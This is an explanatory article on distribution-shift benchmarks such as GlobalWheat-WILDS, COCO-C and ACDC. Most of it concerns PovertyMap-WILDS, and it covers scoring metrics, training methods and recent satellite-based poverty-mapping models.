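# Distribution-shift benchmarks for object detection, segmentation and regression

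## What these benchmarks measure and how they are scored

A distribution-shift benchmark is a standard test of how well a machine-learning model works on data that differs from its training data. This difference is called *distribution shift*. It occurs when someone trains a vision model on images from a few countries, cameras or seasons and then uses it on images from others. An ordinary test set does not show how well a model handles this shift, because researchers usually make one by randomly splitting a single collection of images, so the training and test images come from the same places in the same proportions.

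Much of the research on distribution shift concerns image classification, where the output is one label for a whole image. Seven benchmarks extend this research to other outputs. GlobalWheat-WILDS, COCO-C and COCO-O test object detection, in which a model draws boxes around objects. Three benchmarks test semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel: ACDC, GTA5-to-Cityscapes, and a related protocol that trains only on GTA5. PovertyMap-WILDS tests regression, in which a model predicts a number.

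Wheat shows how large the loss can be. Plant breeders want to count wheat heads, the grain-bearing spikes at the top of the plant, because the number of heads per unit area is the main component of potential yield. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, reports results for Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, trained on overhead photographs from five European countries. The score is the number of heads the detector found, divided by the sum of heads found, heads missed and false alarms. The detector scored 77.1% on other photographs from the same European sessions, but only 17.9% and 16.0% on photographs from two sessions in Maricopa, Arizona. *Global Wheat Head Dataset 2021* (David, Serouart and colleagues, 2021) lists both Arizona sessions as gantry photographs from spring 2020. The pictures have strong contrast, and leaves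 hide some of the heads.

### Domains, source and target

A *domain* is a group of data collected under shared conditions. David and colleagues treat each field session as a domain, with images of the same plot taken in one visit with the same equipment. In PovertyMap-WILDS, a domain is the urban or rural part of one country. A whole video game can also count as a domain. The *source* is the labelled domain or domains that a model learns from, and the *target* is the different domain it is tested on. *In-distribution* (ID) test data are new examples from the training domains, while *out-of-distribution* (OOD) test data come from other domains. The detector's 77.1% in Europe is an ID score, and its 17.9% in Arizona is an OOD score.

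Koh and colleagues write the same idea as a formula. Let $P_d$ be the probability distribution of images and correct answers in domain $d$. The training and test data are then two mixtures of one list of domains, with different weights $q_d$:

$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}\,P_d,\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}\,P_d.$$

The weights in each mixture add up to 1. For the wheat detector, Maricopa has zero weight in the training data and a positive weight in the test data, while the French sessions have a positive weight in training and zero in testing. When no domain has a positive weight in both mixtures, the task is *domain generalization*, in which the model trains without any data from the target domain. When every test domain appears in training and only the proportions change, Koh and colleagues call the problem *subpopulation shift* and usually score a model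 on the domain where it does worst. PovertyMap-WILDS combines the two problems because its test countries are new but both urban and rural areas appear in training.

Because $P_d$ covers images and labels together, the formula allows for two kinds of shift. A domain may change only how things look, as fog does to a street. It may also change which label goes with a given appearance. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points to Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits in which the relationship between image and label depends on the domain. A model that handles every change in appearance can still fail on this dataset.

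### Three ways to make a shift

The most direct way to build a shift into a test is to split real data by place or time. GlobalWheat-WILDS has European fields in its training set and North American and Australian fields in its test set, and PovertyMap-WILDS holds out whole African countries. Such a split reproduces a shift that happens in use, but many things change at once. Wheat variety, planting density, lighting and camera can all differ between France and Arizona, and a low score does not identify which change caused it. COCO-O and ACDC are similar, but they pair newly gathered images (drawings and cartoons in COCO-O, streets in bad weather in ACDC) with an existing dataset that serves as the source.

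Altering images by computer gives much more control. COCO-C starts from COCO, a large dataset of everyday photographs, and adds noise, blur or simulated weather at set strengths. The objects and their boxes do not move, so any drop in the score comes from the alteration. Part of the drop may be due to lost information, since a heavily blurred car is harder to find even for a model trained on blurred cars. Koh and colleagues value such tests for controlled experiments, but they cite evidence that robustness to artificial changes does not necessarily carry over to natural ones.

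A third approach pairs a synthetic dataset with a real one. GTA5 consists of street scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. It is usually paired with Cityscapes, which Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, drew from video of streets in 50 cities. Game images take less work to label, because people have to outline the objects in real photographs by hand. *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Architectures for Semantic Segmentation on 2D images* (2019) counts 5,000 finely and 20,000 coarsely labelled images in Cityscapes. The survey also describes the artificial origin of SYNTHIA, another synthetic street dataset with more than 13,000 labelled images, as a major limitation for driverless cars and similar systems. Training a model on game images and testing it on Cityscapes measures how serious that limitation is.

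### Scores for boxes, pixels and numbers

Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, who ran the annual Pascal Visual Object Classes challenge, distinguish classification, such as deciding whether an image contains a car, from detection, which means finding where the cars are. A predicted box almost never matches the labeller's box exactly, so scoring requires a rule for how close is close enough. The usual measure of closeness is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area they cover together.

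Suppose a true box measures 10 by 10 pixels and a predicted box of the same size lies 2 pixels too far to the right. They overlap in 8 × 10 = 80 pixels and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. If the error grows to 4 pixels, the IoU falls to 60/140, or 0.43. Under the common threshold of 0.5, the first prediction counts as a hit and the second as a miss.

A detector also gives each box a confidence score, and its user can keep many boxes or few. *Precision* is the share of the kept boxes that are hits. *Recall* is the share of the true objects that those boxes find. Joo's *Object Detection Evaluation* describes the standard calculation: sort the boxes from most to least confident, mark each one as a hit or a false alarm, and record precision and recall after each. A second box on the same object counts as a false alarm. *Average precision* (AP) is the area under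 the resulting curve of precision against recall, and the final score is the mean AP over object classes. Suppose the images contain two cars, and the detector's three boxes, in order of confidence, are a hit, a false alarm and a hit. Precision is 1 when the detector has found one car and 2/3 when it has found both, so AP is about 0.83.

COCO uses a stricter version of average precision (AP). It measures precision at 101 evenly spaced recall levels and ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so loosely placed boxes lower the score. COCO-C adds two scores based on AP. mPC is the average AP across corruptions, and rPC is mPC as a share of AP on clean images. For wheat detection, David and colleagues chose plain accuracy instead because they found COCO-style scores less suitable when the labels are uncertain.

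Segmentation uses IoU too, with pixels in place of boxes. For one class, let TP be the pixels a model correctly assigns to it, FP the pixels it wrongly assigns to it and FN the pixels of that class it misses, all counted over the whole test set. The IoU of the class is

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN},$$

and *mean IoU* (mIoU) is the average over classes. Imagine a test set of 100 pixels, 90 of road and 10 of pedestrian. A model gets all the road right but labels 5 of the pedestrian pixels as road. Road then has an IoU of 90/95, or 0.95, pedestrian has 5/10, or 0.50, and the mIoU is 0.72, although 95% of the pixels have the right label. A model that labels everything as road would still get 90% of the pixels right, and its mIoU would be 0.45. Averaging over classes keeps large, easy surfaces from drowning out small objects.

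For regression, PovertyMap-WILDS uses *Pearson r*, the linear correlation between predictions $\hat y_i$ and true values $y_i$, whose averages are $\bar{\hat y}$ and $\bar y$:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y})(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1. Adding a constant to every prediction, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves it unchanged. A model can therefore overestimate every test village's wealth by the same amount without lowering r. For example, if three villages have true wealth scores of −1, 0 and 1 and a model predicts 1, 2 and 3, r is exactly 1. Koh and colleagues compute r separately for urban and rural places and report the lower figure, because much of the overall correlation in earlier models came from distinguishing urban places from rural ones.

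### What a method may use of the target

Methods tested on the same images may have had access to different data. In domain generalization, the method has labelled source data and no target data. *Unsupervised domain adaptation* adds unlabelled target images to the training data. This is often realistic, since a car company can film foggy streets long before anyone labels the footage. In *test-time adaptation*, the model starts without target data and adjusts to the unlabelled test images as they arrive, for instance by recomputing the averages it uses to normalize its internal features. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard domain generalization as the closest approximation to real prediction problems, where nobody foresees exactly how the new data will differ. It is also the hardest of these settings. A ranking that mixes the settings partly reflects how much information each method had, as well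 as how good the method is.

| Benchmark | Output | Origin of the shift | Main score | Target images in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap-WILDS | A number | Real data split by country | Pearson r, lower of urban and rural | None in the original version |
| GlobalWheat-WILDS | Boxes | Real data split by continent | Accuracy at IoU 0.5, averaged over sessions | None in the original version |
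| COCO-C | Boxes | Computer-altered photographs | mPC and rPC, based on AP | None |
| COCO-O | Boxes | Newly gathered images | AP | None |
| GTA5-to-Cityscapes | A class per pixel | Game paired with real streets | mIoU | Unlabelled |
| GTA5 alone | A class per pixel | Game paired with several real datasets | mIoU | None |
| ACDC | A class per pixel | Newly gathered images in bad conditions | mIoU | Depends on the protocol |

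A benchmark's rules can change after its release. WILDS 2.0 added unlabelled data to eight of the ten datasets but did not change the labelled data or the metrics, so older results remain comparable.

Tuning can also let target data influence a method. Every method has settings, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty, and choosing the ones that work best on the target amounts to using target labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three ways to choose settings: holding back part of each training domain, leaving out one whole training domain at a time, and using the target itself. They call the last an "oracle" and do not accept it as a valid way to run a benchmark. Koh and colleagues instead set aside separate validation domains. For wheat, these are sessions in Asia and Sudan that belong to neither the training set nor the test set.

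Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better OOD results by tuning on held-out data from the training domains, while Koh and colleagues did as well or better by tuning on new domains. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain the difference, since WILDS datasets tend to have many domains and the older datasets have a few very different ones.

### Separating the shift from the difficulty of the target

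The difference between the ID and OOD scores, which is 77.1 − 17.9 = 59.2 points for the Arizona session with ripening wheat, can reflect both the distribution shift and how hard the photographs are, because the two scores come from different photographs. Tightly packed heads, for example, are difficult for any detector to tell apart, even one trained on the same field.

Write $A(S\to T)$ for the accuracy of a model trained on the source and tested on the target. The raw gap then splits into two parts:

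$$A(S\to S)-A(S\to T)=\big[A(S\to S)-A(T\to T)\big]+\big[A(T\to T)-A(S\to T)\big].$$

The first bracket compares two models, each tested on the kind of data it was trained on, so it measures how much harder the target is than the source. The second bracket keeps the test images fixed and changes only the training data, so it measures the effect of the shift. The raw gap overstates this effect when the target is harder than the source and understates it when the target is easier.

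A *test-to-test* comparison measures $A(T\to T)$ directly, by training and testing on the target. The comparison is fair only if the target has about as many labelled training images as the source. Koh and colleagues had too few labelled target images for this in all ten of their datasets.

Their usual substitute is the *mixed-to-test* comparison, which keeps the OOD test set but puts some data from its domains into training. For wheat, they moved half of each test session into the training set in place of an equal number of other images, then tested on the remaining half. Accuracy rose from 17.9% to 48.9% on the ripening Arizona wheat and from 16.0% to 34.7% in the other Arizona session. By this measure, the shift accounts for 31.0 of the 59.2 points lost in the ripening field, but only 18.7 of the 61.1 lost in the other. The rest comes from the difficulty of the images. These shares are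 rough because the remaining halves contain only 72 and 53 images.

They may also be too low. A model that has to fit both Europe and Arizona could do worse in Arizona than one trained only on Arizona. The scores also depend on how much target data is in the mixture. On a WILDS dataset of tumour images, Koh and colleagues could use only one of the test hospital's ten slides for training. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, and they expect a larger share would have raised it further.

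The easiest design to run is *train-to-train*, which tests the model on held-out data from its own training domains. It needs no labelled target images for training, but it does not control for difficulty. Koh and colleagues rely on it where the domains are roughly interchangeable, as in a wildlife dataset whose 323 camera locations they divided at random between training and test. Wheat fields on different continents are not interchangeable, so the 77.1% is a poor basis for comparison for them.

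### How WILDS chose its datasets

A dataset had to meet three conditions to enter WILDS. The shift had to substantially reduce the performance of standard models. The split and the score had to match a real use, which Koh and colleagues judged with specialists in each field. The training data had to include domain labels and enough variety to make the problem solvable, because no model can generalize to arbitrary changes. The wheat training set meets the last condition with 18 sessions that cover every growth stage.

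WILDS includes only real shifts that cause a loss of performance, so it is useful for comparing remedies but poorly suited to estimating how often shifts do harm. It also requires varied training domains, whereas the GTA5 protocols train on a single game. With only one source domain, researchers cannot compare domains to find which features are stable, so they have to create variety by other means.

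### Four standard training methods

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses cows and camels to explain why ordinary training can fail. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of cows are on grass in one country and 90% in another, the difference suggests that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow. Ordinary training pools the data from the two countries and loses this information. Three of the four methods that WILDS compares are designed to use it.

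*Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) is ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss on the training set without using domain labels. For a model $f$, a loss $\ell$ and $n$ training examples $(x_i,y_i)$, it minimizes $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$.

CORAL penalizes a network when its features, the numbers it computes from an image before the final prediction, have different statistics in different domains. *Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016) penalizes the distance between the covariance matrices of source and target features, $\frac{1}{4d^2}\lVert C_S-C_T\rVert_F^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. The WILDS version compares the means and covariances of features across the training domains.

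*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) is a method for learning features for which the same final predictor is optimal in every training domain. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues add a penalty that grows when slightly rescaling the predictions would lower the loss in some domain, because the predictor is then not yet optimal there.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss on the worst training domain, $\max_g \mathbb{E}_{g}[\ell]$, instead of the average loss. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) showed that group DRO needs strong regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly, because a perfect fit leaves no training loss to reduce in the worst group.

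In their experiment on the hair colour of celebrities, Group DRO needed strong regularization to outperform ERM. With ordinary settings, both methods classified 41.1% of the worst group correctly. Under a much stronger penalty on large weights, Group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM fell to 37.8%.

Arjovsky and colleagues point out that forcing feature distributions to match across domains, as CORAL does, can remove useful information, because a feature that truly determines the answer may be distributed differently from one domain to the next. Wealth prediction is a plausible example. If one country is richer than another, the features that predict wealth well ought to be distributed differently in the two countries.

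CORAL, IRM and Group DRO have done poorly against ERM in large comparisons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on seven classification datasets, and their well-tuned ERM beat the best published results on four standard ones by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Koh and colleagues found that all three alternatives generally failed to improve on ERM across WILDS. The clear exception was a dataset of online comments, where Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. That dataset tests subpopulation shift, and the groups on which models do poorly are minorities already present in the training data. For wheat, Koh and colleagues tried only Group DRO, because CORAL and IRM are not easy to adapt to a model that outputs boxes.

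## PovertyMap-WILDS: estimating wealth from satellite images in unseen countries

Governments and aid agencies learn where poor people live mostly from household surveys, in which interviewers visit a sample of homes. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) programme, one of the main sources, has run more than 400 surveys in over 90 countries since 1984. In *Poverty Mapping*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a yearly DHS survey in a single country at 1.5 to 2 million US dollars. Few countries are surveyed every year. According to Koh and colleagues, most African countries go at least four years between national surveys of consumption or assets, and seven countries had either never held one or had gone more than a decade without.

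Satellites pass over the same countries every few weeks, so a model trained on images of surveyed countries could estimate wealth in countries without surveys. PovertyMap-WILDS measures how much accuracy such a model loses in countries that were not in its training data.

### Images, assets and displaced villages

Koh and colleagues adapted a dataset that Christopher Yeh and colleagues published in 2020. It covers 19,669 villages in 23 African countries between 2009 and 2016. A "village" here is a cluster of households that the DHS interviewed together, so in a city it is closer to a neighbourhood. Each village has a 224-by-224-pixel image and a single number for wealth.

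The image has eight channels, compared with three in an ordinary photograph. Seven come from Landsat, a series of American Earth-observation satellites, and record different bands of the spectrum. The eighth comes from another satellite and records the brightness of lights at night, which earlier research had linked to poverty. The image covers about 6.7 by 6.7 km, and each Landsat pixel is 30 metres wide. Roads, fields and the outline of a town are visible, but a single house rarely fills a pixel.

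The wealth label comes from survey questions about possessions and housing, such as whether a household owns a radio and what kind of floor it has. Principal component analysis turns the answers into one index. If $z_1,\dots,z_m$ are a household's standardized answers, the index is

$$w=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j z_j,$$

where the weights $a_j$ make $w$ vary as much as possible between households, subject to $\sum_j a_j^2=1$. Assets that tend to occur together, such as a television and a refrigerator, get weights of the same sign. Economists regard an asset index as a less noisy measure of long-run wealth than household spending, and it needs no adjustment for inflation or exchange rates. Its drawback is that it has no natural unit. An index of 0 does not tell an aid agency whether people in the village have enough to eat.

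To protect the people it interviews, the DHS programme shifts each village's published coordinates in a random direction. Researchers give conflicting figures for the distance. Koh and colleagues give a maximum of 2 km in urban areas and 10 km in rural ones. *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (Pettersson and Daoud, 2025) cites the programme's own 2013 report for the same limits, but adds that 99% of rural villages move by at most 5 km and the remaining 1% by up to 10 km. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) lists 2 km for rural and 5 km for urban areas, which looks like an accidental swap.

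An image centred on the published point extends 3.4 km to each side, so it always contains the true position of an urban village. If the published points for rural villages are displaced by distances spread evenly between 0 and 5 km, the image contains the true position about three times in four. In the remaining cases, the model has to match a wealth score to an image of a nearby area. This location error therefore affects rural scores more than urban ones, and no training method can remove it from the test labels.

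### Five sets of held-out countries

The dataset is small enough for Koh and colleagues to repeat the experiment five times with different countries held out. In each repetition, or *fold*, the training set has about 10,000 images from 13 or 14 countries. The ID validation and ID test sets each have about 1,000 other images from the same countries. The OOD validation set has about 4,000 images from four or five other countries, and the OOD test set has about 4,000 from another four or five.

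Both kinds of shift from the previous section occur here. Countries differ in average wealth, from about −0.4 to +0.8 on the index, and may also differ in which visible features indicate wealth. In Kenya and Uganda, researchers have used metal roofs as a sign of richer households and thatch as a sign of poorer ones, but Koh and colleagues warn that the relationship may be reversed elsewhere. The link between green fields and wealth may also vary, because crop health depends on the climate and on what farmers choose to grow. Other features, such as paved roads and links to a city, plausibly indicate much the same thing everywhere, so they could help a model predict wealth in a new country.

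In each of the 23 countries, urban areas are richer on average than rural ones. Mean urban wealth is above zero in all of them, and mean rural wealth is below zero in most. The main score is therefore the lower of the urban and rural correlations.

### The loss across borders

Koh and colleagues train the baseline, a small standard image network called ResNet-18, by ERM to minimize squared error. They stop training when r on the OOD validation countries is highest. The results below are averages over the five folds. In the last row, the training set is the same size but samples all the countries uniformly, including the test countries.

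| Training data | Tested on | Overall r | Rural r | Urban r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 countries | The same countries (ID) | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 13–14 countries | Unseen countries (OOD) | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| All countries (mixed-to-test) | The OOD countries | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Overall r falls by only 0.04 across the border. The main score falls three times as far, from 0.57 to 0.45. (It is slightly below the rural average of 0.46 because Koh and colleagues take the lower correlation in each fold before averaging, and in at least one fold that was the urban one.)

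A correlation of 0.46 is weak for practical purposes. Even after the best linear rescaling of the predictions, the typical error is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the error from predicting the average value for every village. For r = 0.46 this factor is 0.89, so the images reduce the error among rural villages by about 11%. For the mixed-to-test comparison, where r = 0.60, the reduction is 20%.

A model trained with some data from the test countries does as well in them as the ordinary model does in the countries it was trained on, or slightly better. The unseen countries are therefore no harder in themselves, and the shift accounts for the whole loss, which is 0.15 in the main score by the mixed-to-test comparison. In the Arizona wheat fields, by contrast, much of the loss came from the difficulty of the photographs.

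This figure may be a little too high because Koh and colleagues split the ID images at random. Two villages a few kilometres apart can fall in different splits even though their images show much of the same ground, so a network can score well by memorizing places. Yeh and colleagues had prevented any overlap between the areas covered by their ID training, validation and test images. Koh and colleagues accept memorization on the grounds that it becomes a reasonable strategy as surveys cover more of a country. The mixed-to-test model also trains on a random sample of villages, so it probably benefits in the same way.

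The different splits help explain why Koh and colleagues found a much larger drop than Yeh and colleagues, although both used the same groups of OOD countries. Yeh and colleagues measured ID and OOD performance in two separate experiments with different training data. WILDS evaluates one trained model on both test sets, which makes the comparison more direct, but the overlapping images raise the model's ID score.

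Night lights improve accuracy modestly. Removing that channel lowered OOD r by 0.04 overall and by 0.06 in rural areas. The rural drop is a little surprising, because Koh and colleagues suggest that models based on night lights could do worse where nearly everything is dark. The lights still appear to help distinguish some villages from others.

### CORAL, IRM and Group DRO

All three alternatives to ERM can run on this dataset, with each country as a domain, because the output is a single number. None beat ERM. On the main score, ERM reached 0.45, CORAL 0.44, IRM 0.43 and Group DRO 0.39. Overall r was 0.78 for ERM and CORAL, 0.77 for IRM and 0.75 for Group DRO. When Koh and colleagues tuned the strength of the CORAL and IRM penalties, they selected the weakest setting they tried for both, which was the closest to plain ERM. This fits Arjovsky and colleagues' objection to matching features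 across domains.

Small differences between methods, such as 0.02, are hard to judge from the published standard deviations, which are about 0.06 for most of these scores. Koh and colleagues trained one model per fold, and some groups of countries resemble the training countries more than others do. The deviations therefore include differences in difficulty between folds as well as the randomness of training, so a difference smaller than the deviation may still be real.

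Suppose that a method scores 0.37, 0.42, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.52 on the five folds, giving a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.06. A second method that scores 0.02 higher on every fold has a mean of 0.47 and the same standard deviation, but these summary figures don't show that it is better on all five. Methods should be compared fold by fold, which the published averages do not allow.

Repeated training on fixed countries suggests that much of the deviation comes from the folds. *PGrad* (Wang, Grigsby and Qi, 2023) describes a single division into 13 training, 5 validation and 5 test countries, with each run repeated using three random seeds. For its two methods, r on the validation countries varied by 0.006 or less, while the five-fold deviation for ERM is 0.04. The comparison is rough because the methods differ.

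### How a high correlation can mislead

Six invented villages show why the overall r says so little. Three are urban, with wealth 0, 1 and 2, and three are rural, with wealth −2, −1 and 0. A model that can only tell town from country predicts 1 for every urban village and −1 for every rural one. Its correlation with the truth is

$$r=\frac{6}{\sqrt{10\cdot 6}}\approx 0.77,$$

almost the same as the 0.78 of the real baseline in unseen countries. Within the urban group, and within the rural group, the predictions are all identical and contain no information. An agency that used this model to divide aid within a country would send it to the countryside and then have no way to choose between villages. Between countries, the model would rank places only by how rural they are. The separate urban and rural scores in WILDS expose this failure.

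They do not expose errors of level and scale. Take a country A with four villages whose true wealth is −2, −1, 0 and 1, and a model that predicts 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The predictions are too high and too close together, but they lie on a straight line against the truth, so r = 1. A stricter measure is the *coefficient of determination*,

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

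which counts every error at its full size. It equals 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the true average, and it can be negative. Here it is 1 − 7.5/5 = −0.5.

Whether this matters depends on the aid rule. If the agency helps the poorest quarter of villages in country A, the model identifies the right village, but if it helps every village below −0.5, the model misses both villages that qualify.

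The errors can be worse in comparisons between countries. Suppose country B has villages with true wealth of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the model predicts −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so that r is again 1 within the country. Country A is poorer, with a true average of −0.5 against 0.5 for B, but the predicted averages are 0.75 for A and −0.25 for B. A donor who gave more money to the country with lower predicted wealth would favour B, although A is poorer.

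WILDS computes r over all the test countries in a fold together, so some errors of this kind lower the score. Pooling the eight villages reduces r from 1 to 0.41. An error that is the same in every country still doesn't change r. The pooled score also doesn't show whether a model ranks villages badly within countries or gets the countries' levels wrong, although these faults affect different decisions.

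For aid within one country, counting how many of the poorest places a map finds is more informative. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) does this for Sri Lanka. With satellite data alone, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) found 69% of the 25 poorest divisions but only 44% of the 100 poorest local units, which are much smaller. Adding mobile-phone records and features from an image network raised these shares to 86% and 55%. The correlation between predicted and true rankings was 0.76 within rural areas and 0.52 within urban ones, whereas in PovertyMap-WILDS the correlation is higher in urban areas.

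The Sri Lankan data also show a limit of using asset indices as targets. All 1,925 local units below a threshold for very low wealth were rural. City dwellers can be poor in ways that an asset index does not measure, and even a model that predicted the index perfectly would not identify them as poor.

### Location as an extra input

The best published result on the official WILDS splits comes from giving the model each image's location. Crasto and Rolf (2025), in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, reached an r of 0.82 overall and 0.57 on the worse of urban and rural areas. The best entry on the WILDS leaderboard in November 2025 had 0.53 on that second measure.

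Their model keeps the ResNet-18 and adds a second network that turns latitude and longitude into a list of numbers, $\ell$. These numbers then rescale and shift the image features $g(x)$ before the final prediction $h$:

$$\hat y=h\big(\gamma(\ell)\odot g(x)+\beta(\ell)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The same visual feature can thus count for more, or even in the opposite direction, in another part of the continent. This is the flexibility that the example of the metal roofs calls for. It is also the reverse of the approach behind CORAL and IRM, which look for features that work the same way everywhere.

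Crasto and Rolf also trained the location network to predict whether a place is urban or rural, but in their best model this made no difference to the score. When they replaced the coordinates with an urban or rural label, the score fell to 0.43. The best model starts from GeoCLIP, a location network that other researchers had trained on geotagged Flickr photographs, which may have given it prior knowledge of the test countries. A location network trained from scratch still reached 0.56, which suggests that such knowledge does not fully explain the best model's success.

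Coordinates likely help because nearby villages tend to be similarly wealthy, even across a border. Pettersson and Daoud argue that models with latitude and longitude as inputs fail to generalize to unseen countries. Crasto and Rolf's results are evidence against this as a general rule, though coordinates could hardly help much in a country far from all the training data. The score of 0.57 that they report does not show that the gap has closed, because coordinates would probably help in the training countries too. The fair comparison is with a mixed-to-test version of the same model.

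Crasto and Rolf reran the older methods as well. ERM again scored 0.45, but CORAL fell to 0.39 and Group DRO rose to 0.41, the reverse of their order in the original results. The ranking of these methods behind ERM is evidently not stable. (Their published uncertainties are about half as large as those of Koh and colleagues, because they give the standard error of the mean instead of the standard deviation.)

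The other recent results on this dataset are harder to compare. Wang and colleagues reached an overall r of 0.82 by changing the direction of each training step to suppress signals specific to one domain, but they did not report the worse of urban and rural r. As the example of the six villages shows, we cannot tell from overall r alone whether the model improved where improvement is difficult.

### Tempov and the problem of absolute levels

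Researchers now also build much larger models for satellite images, and mostly test them on newer surveys with their own splits. Tempov, which Zheng and colleagues released in April 2026, is a foundation model for wealth estimation. They first trained it without wealth labels on three million pairs of Landsat images from about 250,000 settlements. Each pair shows the same place in different seasons of one year. One copy of the network is trained on one image to match the output that a second, slowly changing copy produces from the other. This encourages the network to learn features that reflect stable things, such as streets and buildings, rather than the colour of the fields in a given month.

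Zheng and colleagues then adapted the model to survey data by training a small number of added weights. For each place it outputs a prediction $\hat y$ and a variance $\hat\sigma^2$, and training minimizes

$$\log\hat\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{\hat\sigma^2}.$$

A high variance reduces the penalty for a large error, but the first term penalizes high variance everywhere. The model can therefore give less weight to labels that look unreliable, for instance because the coordinates are wrong.

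For Africa, Zheng and colleagues used 42,993 survey clusters from 34 countries. In their strictest test, they held out one country for testing and split the other 33 between training and validation. The squared correlation r² stayed above 0.65 (r above about 0.81). They acknowledge that absolute wealth levels are a problem across borders, so the model ranks places by wealth better than it predicts their absolute wealth, a milder form of the problem in country A above.

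Although an r of 0.78 corresponds to an r² of 0.61, the out-of-country result does not show that Tempov beats the WILDS models, because Tempov trained on more countries and later surveys. Tempov's figure also combines urban and rural places, so part of it may again reflect the difference in wealth between them.

When Tempov trained on all countries, including earlier and same-year data from the target, r² was 0.68 and R² was 0.63. Models trained on the target country alone did about as well, with 0.68 and 0.64, so data from other countries added little once local labels were available.

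Better labels appear to help more. Tempov reached an average R² of about 0.86 in Malawi and 0.74 in Mozambique, which both have full censuses with accurate locations. On ordinary DHS data from Kenya, Nigeria and Bangladesh, its average was 0.66. The countries differ in other ways too, but sparse and displaced survey data probably limit scores like those in WILDS in a way that a better network cannot overcome.

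### AlphaEarth features and honest error margins

Pettersson and Daoud replaced satellite images with features from AlphaEarth, a Google model that summarizes the satellite data for any place on land in 64 numbers. The features for about 16,600 survey clusters and more than 167,000 other settlements in 25 African countries fit in 46 megabytes, while the equivalent images would take more than 50 gigabytes. A small network trained on the survey clusters alone reached an R² of 0.55. Linking each cluster to the known settlements within its possible displacement radius raised this to 0.57, a gain smaller than the variation between folds. To account for the displaced coordinates, they also tried spreading each wealth label over all the places where the village might really be. This lowered R² to 0.47 or less, probably because the list of settlements was incomplete and they assumed that small places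 were as likely as large ones to be the surveyed village.

These folds separate surveys, not countries. The model Pettersson and Daoud tested on Kenya's 2022 survey had Kenya's 2020 survey in its training data, so 0.57 is not an out-of-country result.

A model with a high R² can still make large errors in individual places. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, trained a network on sequences of Landsat and night-light images from roughly 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. Its R² of 0.75 is near the top of the published range. They calculated how wide an interval around each prediction must be to contain the true value 90% of the time. On a wealth index from 0 to 100, the median width was 28.7 points. An interval of that width centred on the average runs from households with basic floors and few durable goods to households with a television and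 a refrigerator.

The width follows from the definition of R². The typical error is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times the spread of the data, so a model with R² = 0.75 explains three quarters of the variance but still has a typical error half as large as the spread.

With the poverty line set at 20 points, the plain predictions therefore misclassified 20% of the neighbourhoods below it and 13% of those above it. Pettersson and colleagues hold both error rates to 5% by letting the method abstain. It then classifies 69% of cases and leaves the rest for surveyors to visit. In most of these tests, the held-out areas were separate from the training areas but in the same countries. The network predicted for entirely new countries only in a simulation of aid payments, where the method still relied on a small local survey to set its error margins.

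Prediction intervals must also hold for urban and rural places separately. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses a modified version of the data from Yeh and colleagues, covering 7,535 places from 2014 to 2016. Intervals calibrated on only urban or only rural places were too narrow and missed too many true values. A method that calibrates for both at once kept its target coverage in the group with the lower coverage.

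A small local survey can repair wrong levels too. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, build on a simple estimate of a country's average wealth. Given predictions $f(\tilde X_j)$ for $N$ places without survey data and true values $Y_i$ for $n$ surveyed places, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-f(X_i)\big).$$

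In country A, the predictions average 0.75 and are too high by 1.25 on average, so the corrected estimate is −0.5, which is the true value. A real survey of a few villages would measure the average error only roughly, and the corrected estimate is more precise when the errors vary less from village to village. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore use the same survey to adapt the model before applying the correction. They also weight the original predictions and the adaptation separately, and prove that with the best weights and a large enough survey, the estimate is at least as precise as the survey average alone.

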